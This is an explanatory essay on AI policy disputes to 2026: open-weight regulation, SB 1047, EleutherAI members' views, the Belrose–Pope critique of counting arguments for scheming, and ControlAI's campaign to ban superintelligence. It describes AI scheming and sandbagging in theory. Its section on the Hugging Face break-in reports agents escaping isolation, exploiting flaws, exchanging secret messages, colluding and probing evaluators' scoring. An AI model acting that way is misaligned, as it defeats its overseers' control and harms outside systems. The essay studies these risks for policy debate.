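New abilities have usually appeared in closed models first, which gives officials some warning. The NTIA wanted the government to measure how long open models took to catch up. MIRI's rough estimate in March 2024 was about two years. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimated that the gap was about six months and had been for several years, so part of the difference from MIRI's figure may come from how people measure the gap. If six months is right, officials have much less time to prepare than MIRI's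 estimate implied.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill introduced by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of powerful AI models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to put safeguards in place against "critical harms", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). It also provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute and a state body to oversee these developers.

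On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener to ask for changes to the bill. They praised CalCompute, the kind of public investment Biderman had requested from the Senate. They said they supported effective regulation but thought the bill would harm researchers and small businesses that depended on open models.

Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model, and some modified versions of it, would not cause or enable a critical harm. The three organisations found this wording too vague and doubted that anyone could responsibly make such a promise. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

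The comparison to a word processor is fair for a model that adds little to what a criminal could do alone, but it works less well if the model provides the expertise. MIRI had warned the NTIA that AI could explain dangerous information in terms a particular user would understand, or automate much of a cyberattack, neither of which a word processor can do.

Both sides accepted that a developer cannot control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. EleutherAI and its partners argued that developers should therefore not be held responsible for their users, while MIRI argued that developers should not publish a model unless they were confident that it would not cause significant harm. Both positions have drawbacks. If the law excuses developers and the police cannot find the users, nobody has much incentive to prevent a rare disaster. If developers are liable for everything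 users do, perhaps only very rich companies will dare to publish.

The three organisations also warned that startups and universities would soon pass the bill's computing threshold, and that from 2027 a new Frontier Model Division would have wide freedom to decide which models the law covered. Until then, the bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. A standard estimate of the number of calculations, C, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is:

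C ≈ 6 × N × D

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on about 472 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,800 times below the threshold. As computing became cheaper, more developers might have passed that threshold, but a university that could spend $100 million on one model would hardly count as a small developer. The stronger worry was that a large company that feared liability might stop publishing the models that small developers build on.

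A week after the letter, amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". These changes addressed two of the organisations' complaints, but Anthropic had asked for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much the organisations' letter mattered. Mozilla (2024) still had serious concerns when the legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

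### The 2026 letter and the federal bills

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Chinese developers made the best open models, so a ban would have cut American users off from them. On 24 July Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft had organised. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on models that people can download. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI.

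Hugging Face, EleutherAI's partner in the European and Californian campaigns, was among the first to sign the letter. It is unconfirmed whether EleutherAI signed, and press coverage named the large companies. EleutherAI is also not known to have taken a position on the two AI bills that members of Congress introduced that month. Its recent contribution to the dispute has been research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, an approach MIRI had called promising in 2024.

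The blogger thezvi described both bills in *AI #179 Part 2*. The FRONTIER Act would require safety plans and incident reports, create an emergency power to shut down AI systems, and permanently override state laws. Its full licensing rules would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to cut off a model in a crisis. Its sponsors were responding partly to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

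Nobody can build a kill switch for a model that strangers run on their own computers, and the Kill Switch Act avoided this problem by covering only models that a company hosts itself. It therefore left out the models that would be hardest to stop. EleutherAI had complained in 2023 that the EU would burden small developers with rules designed for large ones, whereas these bills put most of the burden on large companies. Some supporters of open models still worried that a regulator could later change the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, much as EleutherAI and its partners had worried about California's Frontier Model Division.

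The companies that signed the letter relied heavily on arguments about national leadership. They argued that the United States needed a strong open ecosystem and would not win with a single frontier model. Shepard (2026) pointed out that wider use of open models could also increase Nvidia's chip sales. That does not make the companies wrong, but their support is weak evidence about whether open models are safe.

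EleutherAI had objected to letting a handful of companies decide the future of AI, but several of those companies were now defending open weights. Their support complicates EleutherAI's argument about concentration of power. When models are free, customers have more to spend on the chips and cloud services that run them, so some of the power that open weights take from companies selling access to models goes to companies selling hardware.

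Astral Codex Ten made a better case about power, arguing that open weights are the only way an AI can belong to its user. If people come to depend on AI for nearly everything, a company that can change or withdraw it will have great power over them. Leahy's fears suggest a limit to this argument, because giving everyone a copy of a superintelligence doesn't give anyone power over it if nobody can control it.

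Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". Like Biderman in 2023, the signatories argued that relying on closed models was not inherently safe, since closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, because the agents that carried it out belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed.

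Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. According to thezvi, he said that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open models, but he disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. Such a rule would spare developers of weak models the paperwork that EleutherAI had complained about, but it could also stop developers from publishing strong models.

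Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that most AI safety organisations seemed to have stayed neutral on open weights, and he defended this as a political strategy. He expected criminals to use open models for hacking, and perhaps for small biological attacks, before anyone could use them to kill on a huge scale. He thought governments would react quickly to these smaller harms, as they had to earlier disasters. But a superintelligence planning to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so he thought safety advocates should save their influence for preventing a takeover.

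A ban after the first serious attack would stop new releases, but the attacker's model and every copy of it would still be in circulation. The author also admitted that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a much deadlier one became possible, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast.

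## 2023 to 2026: members who doubt the takeover argument or work inside labs and governments

Nora Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability, thinks a central argument for expecting AI to hide its intentions until it is ready to take over provides no evidence that it would. Scott Alexander had expected such deception from a superintelligence that wanted to take over. Belrose has also opposed a pause in AI development. Leo Gao and Sid Black, who founded EleutherAI with Leahy, are hard to place on either side. Gao works at OpenAI and has called for the race between AI companies to slow down, and Black tests AI systems for the British government.

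### Belrose's case against a pause

In September 2023, six months after Leahy signed the pause letter, the EA Forum held a debate about pausing AI. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Governments do not pause most new technologies, so she thought supporters of this pause had the burden of showing that it would help. One critic answered that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, and that anyone who thinks AI does has already met that burden. But a serious danger is only a reason to act, and Belrose's main claim was that a pause was the wrong action to take.

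Belrose thought alignment researchers needed to try their ideas on real systems and see what failed. Before large language models, they had worked mostly from theory and, in her view, had spread misleading ideas, such as a false analogy between training and evolution. She expected a pause to bring another "winter" in which plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because nobody could test it.

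EleutherAI's experience only partly supports her. Outside researchers had made good use of GPT-J, but they also quickly adopted Pythia, whose models were all far weaker than GPT-4, so a pause at GPT-4's level would have left them plenty to study.

By 2026, AI agents were helping with alignment research, which was a newer reason to want better models. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless. He changed his mind after seeing how much agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and now thought six more months might be decisive. Belrose could point out that a long pause starting in 2023 would have prevented anyone from building those agents. Someone who wants a pause now could reply that the agents make each month of delay more valuable.

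Belrose also feared a sudden jump in ability when a pause ended, because chips would have kept improving in the meantime. If the computing power that a laboratory can afford grows fourfold each year, then after a three-year pause it could train a model with 64 (4³) times as much computing power as its last one, and nobody would have studied models of intermediate scale.

Limits on chips would make this jump smaller. Some supporters of a halt agree that it would have to cover more than training runs. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), an Anthropic researcher was about 70 per cent confident that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, but was much more pessimistic about one that did not cover improvements in hardware and algorithms.

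Finally, Belrose expected a pause to push research into secrecy or into countries with looser rules. A critic suggested that one country's pause could be a stopgap until stronger international regulation was ready. Belrose asked whether the stopgap would be worse than nothing if other countries never joined.

She later added a note giving two separate objections to a global pause. She doubted that anyone could establish one that worked. If someone did, she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would create too great a risk of permanent global tyranny, which she regarded as itself an existential risk.

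Campaigners have to answer both objections, but answering one can strengthen the other, because looser rules are less likely to produce a tyranny but easier to evade. ControlAI is betting that intermediate measures such as licences and international inspection would be enough. That is more plausible while training dangerous models requires enormous data centres. If better algorithms let people train them at home, as Leahy thinks they might, enforcement would require much closer supervision of ordinary people.

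### The counting argument for scheming

People who expect alignment to be hard often say that training may only teach an AI to play a nice character, without making it adopt the goals its developers intended. In a comment under her essay on the pause, Belrose replied that this makes the problem sound more mysterious than it is. She wrote that an AI has internalised a goal, roughly, if it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations. The question is then how neural networks generalise, which researchers already knew a fair amount about.

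In February 2024 she used a similar idea to argue against the fear of scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responded to a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher.

The argument they attacked starts from the premise that a model with the wrong aims can behave as well in training as one with the right aims. Only a few goals would make a model honestly helpful, but a schemer could have any of a vast number. The conclusion is that if both kinds of model do equally well in training, training will probably produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later post, describes the general pattern as expecting an X when there are many more Xs than Ys, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

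Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs, and someone shows it n new pictures. There are 2ⁿ ways to label them, and every one is consistent with perfect answers on the training pictures. Only one is entirely correct, so if all were equally likely:

P(all n correct) = 1 / 2ⁿ

For 100 pictures, that is less than one chance in 10³⁰. Someone who only counted possibilities would expect the network to memorise its training pictures and guess at random on all others. Real networks usually do much better because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope concluded that the number of possible schemers is no evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

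Their point is easier to see if the odds are written out. Let N be the number of possible models of each kind that would do well in training, and w the average chance that training produces any particular one of them:

P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = (N schemer / N non-schemer) × (w schemer / w non-schemer)

A simple counting argument assumes the second ratio is 1. If schemers outnumber other models by a million to one, but training is ten million times as likely to arrive at any given non-schemer as at any given schemer, training will produce a non-schemer ten times out of eleven. The example of cats and dogs shows that the ratio need not be 1, but it doesn't establish what the ratio is for schemers.

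### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Even some readers who criticised the essay accepted that simple counting was a weak argument. Carlsmith had also given a vaguer version, which he found more persuasive. He argued that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid all of them. Belrose and Pope thought this failed too, because someone could have made the same argument about models memorising their training data. But the vaguer version is only an argument against dismissing scheming without a reason, which is hard to refute with one example of counting going wrong.

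One reader objected that Belrose and Pope were using hindsight. Networks generalise well today partly because engineers spent years finding designs and training methods that prevent memorising. Before engineers had those methods, it would have been right to worry about memorising, and nobody has comparable methods for preventing scheming. Engineers could also see when a network had memorised its training data and try again, but they might get only one chance with a powerful schemer.

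A deeper problem with the analogy is that success on ordinary tests is good evidence against memorising but much weaker evidence against scheming. A network that has only memorised its training pictures will do badly on the first new ones it sees, whereas a schemer will do well on new examples for as long as it believes someone is checking. Belrose and Pope could answer that nothing in training would favour the extra machinery needed for a hidden long-term plan. That may be true, but it is a claim about how training works and needs its own evidence.

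An experiment by Langosco and colleagues partly supports both sides. They trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right and ignored it. So a program can do very well in training and still learn a goal that its developers did not intend. But when the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the program made this mistake much less often. The program also wasn't deceiving anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that knows it is in training.

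Belrose and Pope also left some of Carlsmith's case unanswered. In one story from his report, a model picks up a slightly wrong aim early in training, later becomes clever enough to understand its situation, and then behaves well so that its developers will not change the aim. This story depends on the order in which a model learns things rather than on a counting argument.

Developers can also lose control of models that aren't scheming. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. Their aim seems to have concerned that test. They did something their developer had not wanted, and they did not need a secret plan for the world to do it. Even if Belrose and Pope are right about schemers, this kind of problem would still need solving.

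The dispute matters for the campaign to ban superintelligence because campaigners need a reason to think that training will not produce the aims developers intend. The researcher turntrout, who wrote a companion memo after reading a draft of the essay, worried that activists and lobbyists in Washington were basing proposals on unsound arguments. Leahy and his colleagues could drop the counting argument and still say that nobody knows how to check what aims a model has learned. That would be a reason for caution, but it would not show that disaster was likely.

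### Leo Gao at OpenAI

Gao left EleutherAI for OpenAI and was still on its technical staff in July 2026. He was the lead author of the Pile paper, which described stopping a technology as nearly impossible, but he now thinks people have to slow AI development.

In September 2025, *Safety researchers should take a public stance* urged worried employees of AI companies to say openly that they would prefer a ban on AGI. A commenter whom colleagues called Leo, evidently Gao, replied that he had already been "repeatedly loud and explicit" about this. He thought it was really bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it from killing everyone, and he wished "we could coordinate to not do that". A Google DeepMind researcher agreed with him but called his statement "much softer and hypothetical" compared with a demand for a ban.

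A month later Gao supported a less hypothetical proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter published on 22 October and signed by celebrities, politicians and AI scientists. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Nolan (2025) covered the letter that day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a newsletter item reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse, named Gao as a signatory who worked at OpenAI.

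Few of his colleagues joined him. By November, four current OpenAI employees had signed, along with six from Anthropic and five from Google DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Nobody in the leadership of those companies had signed.

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. According to a count that thezvi reproduced, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees and 3 per cent of OpenAI's had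 signed by the first evening.

Gao went further in the comment he left with his signature, comparing AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that no company or country would stop alone, and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes his comment in a list of signatories and comments copied from the website.

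In the 2025 discussion, the Google DeepMind researcher had doubted that even 50 employees would publicly ask for everyone, including their own company, to be shut down. The 2026 statement does not prove that researcher wrong. The 15 who had signed the call for a prohibition by November 2025 are a closer comparison. Many more people signed in 2026 because they only had to support preparing for a slowdown.

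Gao does not fit into either of the groups Leahy wanted to separate, supporters and opponents of private companies building AGI. He works for one of these companies but has signed a call for a prohibition much like the one Leahy wants.

Gao's statements do not explain why he stays at OpenAI, but others in the 2025 discussion gave reasons for their own choices. The Anthropic researcher who favoured a moratorium worked on making models more capable, hoping to give Anthropic more influence, but considered the faster progress a drawback. The Google DeepMind researcher thought a ban was politically unachievable and expected to do more good by improving the company from inside. A critic of this approach answered that if worried researchers keep quiet to protect their influence, politicians will conclude that nothing is wrong. That criticism does not apply to Gao, who has spoken publicly.

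These statements also don't show what he thinks about publishing weights. He co-wrote *GPT-NeoX-20B*, which defended release only for that model at that time. A ban on superintelligence would still allow people to publish weaker models.

Gonçalo Paulo, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, signed the 2026 statement, so at least one current staff member agreed with part of what Gao wants. His signature does not commit the institute, but it shows that someone can work on open models and also want governments to be able to slow frontier AI development.

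### Sid Black at the UK's AI Security Institute

After Conjecture, Black joined the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), the government body that tests advanced models. *Sid Black*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as a research scientist who builds autonomy evaluations. These test what an AI agent can do over a long task without human direction. AISI's *Sid Black* listed him as a research engineer in April 2026.

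According to MATS, he is interested in working out which threats from autonomous agents matter, setting standards for testing them, and making society more resilient to dangers nobody has predicted. He also works on predictive evaluations and white-box evaluations, in which testers examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. A government institute could arrange private access with a company for white-box evaluations, without anyone publishing the weights.

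Black's work also bears on how to tell when a model is too dangerous to release, a question EleutherAI had left open. Developers could use a reliable test for dangerous autonomy to decide when to withhold a model, and regulators could use it to decide which systems to forbid. How reliable such tests can be depends partly on whether Belrose and Pope are right. If models do not scheme, good behaviour in a test is useful evidence of their later behaviour, but a scheming model that recognised the test might deliberately perform poorly to look harmless.

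Neither profile gives Black's estimate of the danger or his opinion on a ban. His job shows that he thinks the risks are worth measuring, but people with almost any level of concern could think that.

### Where five members stand

The table adds Leahy and Stella Biderman for comparison. A cell is blank if the person does not answer the question in the statements described so far. The last column records what each person would restrict, because someone could want to prohibit superintelligence without wanting to stop all work on frontier models.

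| Person | How likely is catastrophe? | Should developers publish weights? | Should frontier development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Expects superintelligence to destroy whichever nation builds it | Defended releasing GPT-J; in 2024 thought Llama 3 had made AGI easier to build | Yes, with a ban on superintelligence for at least 20 years |
| Leo Gao | Gives no figure, but thinks survival depends on slowing the race | In 2022, yes for GPT-NeoX-20B | Slow the race, and prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |
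| Sid Black | | In 2022, yes for GPT-NeoX-20B | |
| Nora Belrose | Gives no figure here, but rejects the counting argument for scheming | | No; thinks even a global pause would do more harm than good |
| Stella Biderman | | Yes, and has opposed rules that would burden open developers | |

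## 2024 to 2026: the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

The ban that Leahy wants depends on lawmakers, and in late 2024 very few had taken a position on superintelligence. When ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians that December, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. By September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers were asking their prime minister to support a ban, and two members of the US Congress had introduced a bill for one.

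### ControlAI's ties to Conjecture

ControlAI came out of the same circle as Conjecture, and people moved between the two, so ControlAI's agreement with Leahy is not an independent check on his conclusions. Miotti, for example, had worked on AI policy at Conjecture and later helped Leahy write *The Compendium*. It is unconfirmed whether Conjecture ever funded ControlAI.

ControlAI's early work included a campaign against deepfakes, which are a form of misuse. A law against them would not address loss of control. ControlAI has since narrowed its aims and refuses to support policies that do not address the risk of extinction, giving moratoriums on data centres as an example. It began briefing members of Congress and their staff in mid-2025, and Leahy now directs that work.

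### From first contact to signature

Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), explained the strategy in March 2026 in *ControlAI 2025 impact report*. He thinks countries will not make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence until they take it at least as seriously as nuclear war. ControlAI therefore starts by making politicians aware of the danger. It hopes enough of them will then support national bans and a treaty modelled on those limiting nuclear weapons.

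With each politician, the staff follow the same steps:

1. They write to the politician without an introduction and ask for a meeting.
2. At the meeting they explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction.
3. They ask the politician to sign a statement, which ControlAI publishes with the politician's name.
4. They encourage the politician to speak about the issue in public.
5. They help willing supporters to arrange debates or propose changes to the law.

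About three members of staff did this work in Britain. The British total grew quickly at first:

| Date | Lawmakers supporting the campaign |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | "Scores" of UK parliamentarians, in a Guardian headline |
| January 2026 | More than 110 in the UK |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 in the UK: 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures |
| August 2026 | More than 125 in the UK and more than 30 in Canada |

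By August, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. The British figure had hardly changed since May, so either recruitment had slowed or the website was out of date.

About 48.5 per cent of the British politicians who met ControlAI and were not already supporters signed after the meeting. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May, which at that rate would have produced about 78 signatures. It had 125, so many of the other signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza leaves those people out of the success rate. The rate may fall as the campaign goes on, because politicians who agree to meet an unfamiliar group are likely to be more interested than those who ignore the invitation.

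lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. Part of their result depends on whom they count. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. If only Westminster counts, ControlAI gained about 70 supporters a year, roughly half of them peers. That is slower than the People's Pledge, though still faster than the 45 a year of Zero Hour, a climate campaign. ControlAI did have a harder start, since most politicians already had an opinion about Europe or the climate.

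Results abroad are more recent. In Canada, where the campaign asks for a prohibition, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary committees also held hearings on superintelligence. Leahy told one committee that the most important thing was "to fully arrest the development of truly superintelligent, dangerous AI", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He distinguished this from "dual-use precursors", technology with both safe and dangerous uses, which he thought countries could negotiate over.

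ControlAI's figure of more than 100 US briefings includes meetings with staff. lgonza counted briefings with 18 of the 535 members of Congress and with staff at more than 90 offices. A meeting with an aide does not commit anyone to a vote, though it can matter a great deal in Washington.

### Letters, videos and polls

By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used ControlAI's website to send over 160,000 messages to their representatives. Most must have gone to American politicians, because lgonza puts the British total at a little over 10,000. lgonza estimates that the British emails directly produced between five and ten signatures, which is at least a thousand emails for each one, compared with two meetings. The emails may still help indirectly, since politicians have more reason to accept a briefing on superintelligence if their constituents have written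 to them about it.

By January 2026, the group had also collaborated on 14 online videos with creators who together had more than 20 million subscribers, according to Andrea's report. Subscriber counts are a poor measure of how many people watched those videos. It is unconfirmed whether ControlAI paid the creators.

Polls can give politicians another reason to listen by reassuring them that a position is popular, and ControlAI lists a *Time* article about a poll on AI law among its press coverage. Polls are weaker evidence of how people would vote once opponents had told them about a ban's possible downsides.

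### What a signature is worth

The British statement's 125 signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not ask for a ban, so a politician who wanted only compulsory safety tests could sign it. The signatures are therefore evidence of concern about superintelligence, but not of support for prohibition.

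Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter partly answers the objection, because its signatories endorsed an actual ban.

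But the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law unless the government makes time for it. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on the bill's principles, for 13 November, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place.

Ministers also hear much more from AI companies than from ControlAI. lgonza found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of parliament and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Still, the industry has directed its effort at the people who decide which bills the government will support.

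A list of names can still lead to a law. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign for a climate law and persuaded 412 MPs, most of the House of Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years later. Signing ControlAI's statement is a harder commitment than signing a motion, and only about 7 per cent of MPs supported the statement in May 2026.

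ControlAI also helped draft an amendment that Sobel proposed to a government cybersecurity bill in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment is much milder than a ban, and a politician who dislikes prohibition could easily vote for it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

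### The Hugging Face break-in as campaign evidence

In July 2026 campaigners gained a real incident to cite, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Ashby's summary of Leahy's account, an AI system struggled with a test and decided it would be easier to steal the answers. It found an unknown flaw, got out of its isolated computer and reached the internet. It then found another in Hugging Face's systems and took the data it wanted.

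On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, cited the same incident when they announced their bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, described over 1,000 agents that had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and quoted one that read "We should obey collective". It added that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice.

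In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which supports the campaigners' claim that many agents were involved. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Sanders's figure is therefore accurate for the agents that communicated but too high for those that attacked.

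Leahy's account is that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how their evaluators were scoring the test. Leahy's version is easier to explain to a politician, because everyone understands cheating in an exam. METR's version may be more worrying, because an agent that learns what its evaluators reward can look good on many tests, whereas a stolen answer key helps with only one.

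The incident is strong evidence that a leading company can lose track of hundreds of agents at once, but weaker evidence for a ban on superintelligence. By ControlAI's definition these agents were nowhere near superintelligent, so a law against superintelligence alone would not have prevented the attack. Someone could instead conclude that companies need to isolate their agents better and monitor them more closely. Campaigners reply that if OpenAI could not contain these agents, it has no chance with far more capable ones. That inference is reasonable if containment methods improve more slowly than the agents do, which one incident cannot show.

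### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Its two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is about 180 times what EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B, but a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Congress would have to fund the department and the president would have to fill its senior posts, so a hostile government could make the pause very long.

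People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Sanders's office compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

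Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

ControlAI's involvement in the bill is unconfirmed, and neither the senator's announcement nor Cappelletti's report mentions the group. Its staff had visited so many congressional offices that they may well have briefed the sponsors. Miotti also published his article in *Time* calling for a prohibition on the day the bill appeared. He may have coordinated the timing, or simply thought it was a good day to publish. The evidence is much clearer in Britain, where ControlAI helped to draft Sobel's amendment and published the letter supporting his bill.

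Parts of the American bill also go further than ControlAI's main demand. The bill would stop work on every new system above the computing threshold, including any specialised AI that the group would allow.

Some people who take the danger seriously did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In July the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of dangerous AI, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers thought people could slow superintelligence but not prevent it forever, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If they are right, a permanent ban will eventually fail, though the delay might still be useful.

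### Which systems a ban would cover

A criminal law against superintelligence needs a definition that lets developers tell in advance whether they would break the law. Campaigners have used several definitions. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), published in *Time*, defined superintelligence by comparing it with people at every kind of mental task, while ControlAI's website defines it by power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defined it more broadly than the bill they introduced three weeks later.

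| Source | Superintelligence is AI that… |
|---|---|
| Miotti, November 2025 | outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks |
| ControlAI, August 2026 | is more powerful than any individual, company or nation |
| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so |
| Stan, on the bill of 23 September 2026 | beats human performance in most domains or tasks |

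Both versions of the bill also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

These definitions would ban very different systems. An AI that was better than people at 95 per cent of mental tasks would be banned under the bill's definition but not under Miotti's. The summary's wording might have covered models already on sale, since a model can match people at a broad range of tasks without surpassing them at most tasks. The sponsors seem to have had good reason to narrow that wording, but a court would still have to decide how to count tasks to determine what "most" means.

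The bill also prohibits systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, a provision Del Schlangen objected to in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One of the six is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors had written in a press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can also do the second. By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' present models. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or use one, even inside a company.

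A supporter might answer that these models are dangerous and that the bill is meant to outlaw them. That position is consistent, but it is harder to win support for it than for a ban on a machine nobody has built. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Schlangen pointed out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Punishing recklessness makes sense when a mistake could be irreversible, but less so when an engineer cannot tell whether the bill prohibits a system. Some researchers might abandon harmless work to be safe.

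The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objected that a ban would forgo the benefits of more capable AI. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026) that such AI could speed up medicine and science and lower prices for families. ControlAI's reply is in the statement that British politicians sign, which praises specialised AI for these same benefits. The two groups therefore disagree about how much of the benefit requires a general system. If a specialised model can find new drugs almost as well as a general one, little would be lost under a ban, but the loss could be very large if the best scientific tool turns out to be a general model that is good at nearly everything.

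Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, raised a different problem with the 2025 statement that Gao signed. The statement would lift its prohibition once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and Ball asked how anyone could prove that without building it. He expected governments to set up an official project to do so, which he called "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", as the Marketing AI Institute reported. The Sanders and Casar bill avoids this problem because its ban is permanent, but the ban would remain even if scientists learned to control superintelligence, unless a later Congress repealed it.

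### Inspection and rival states

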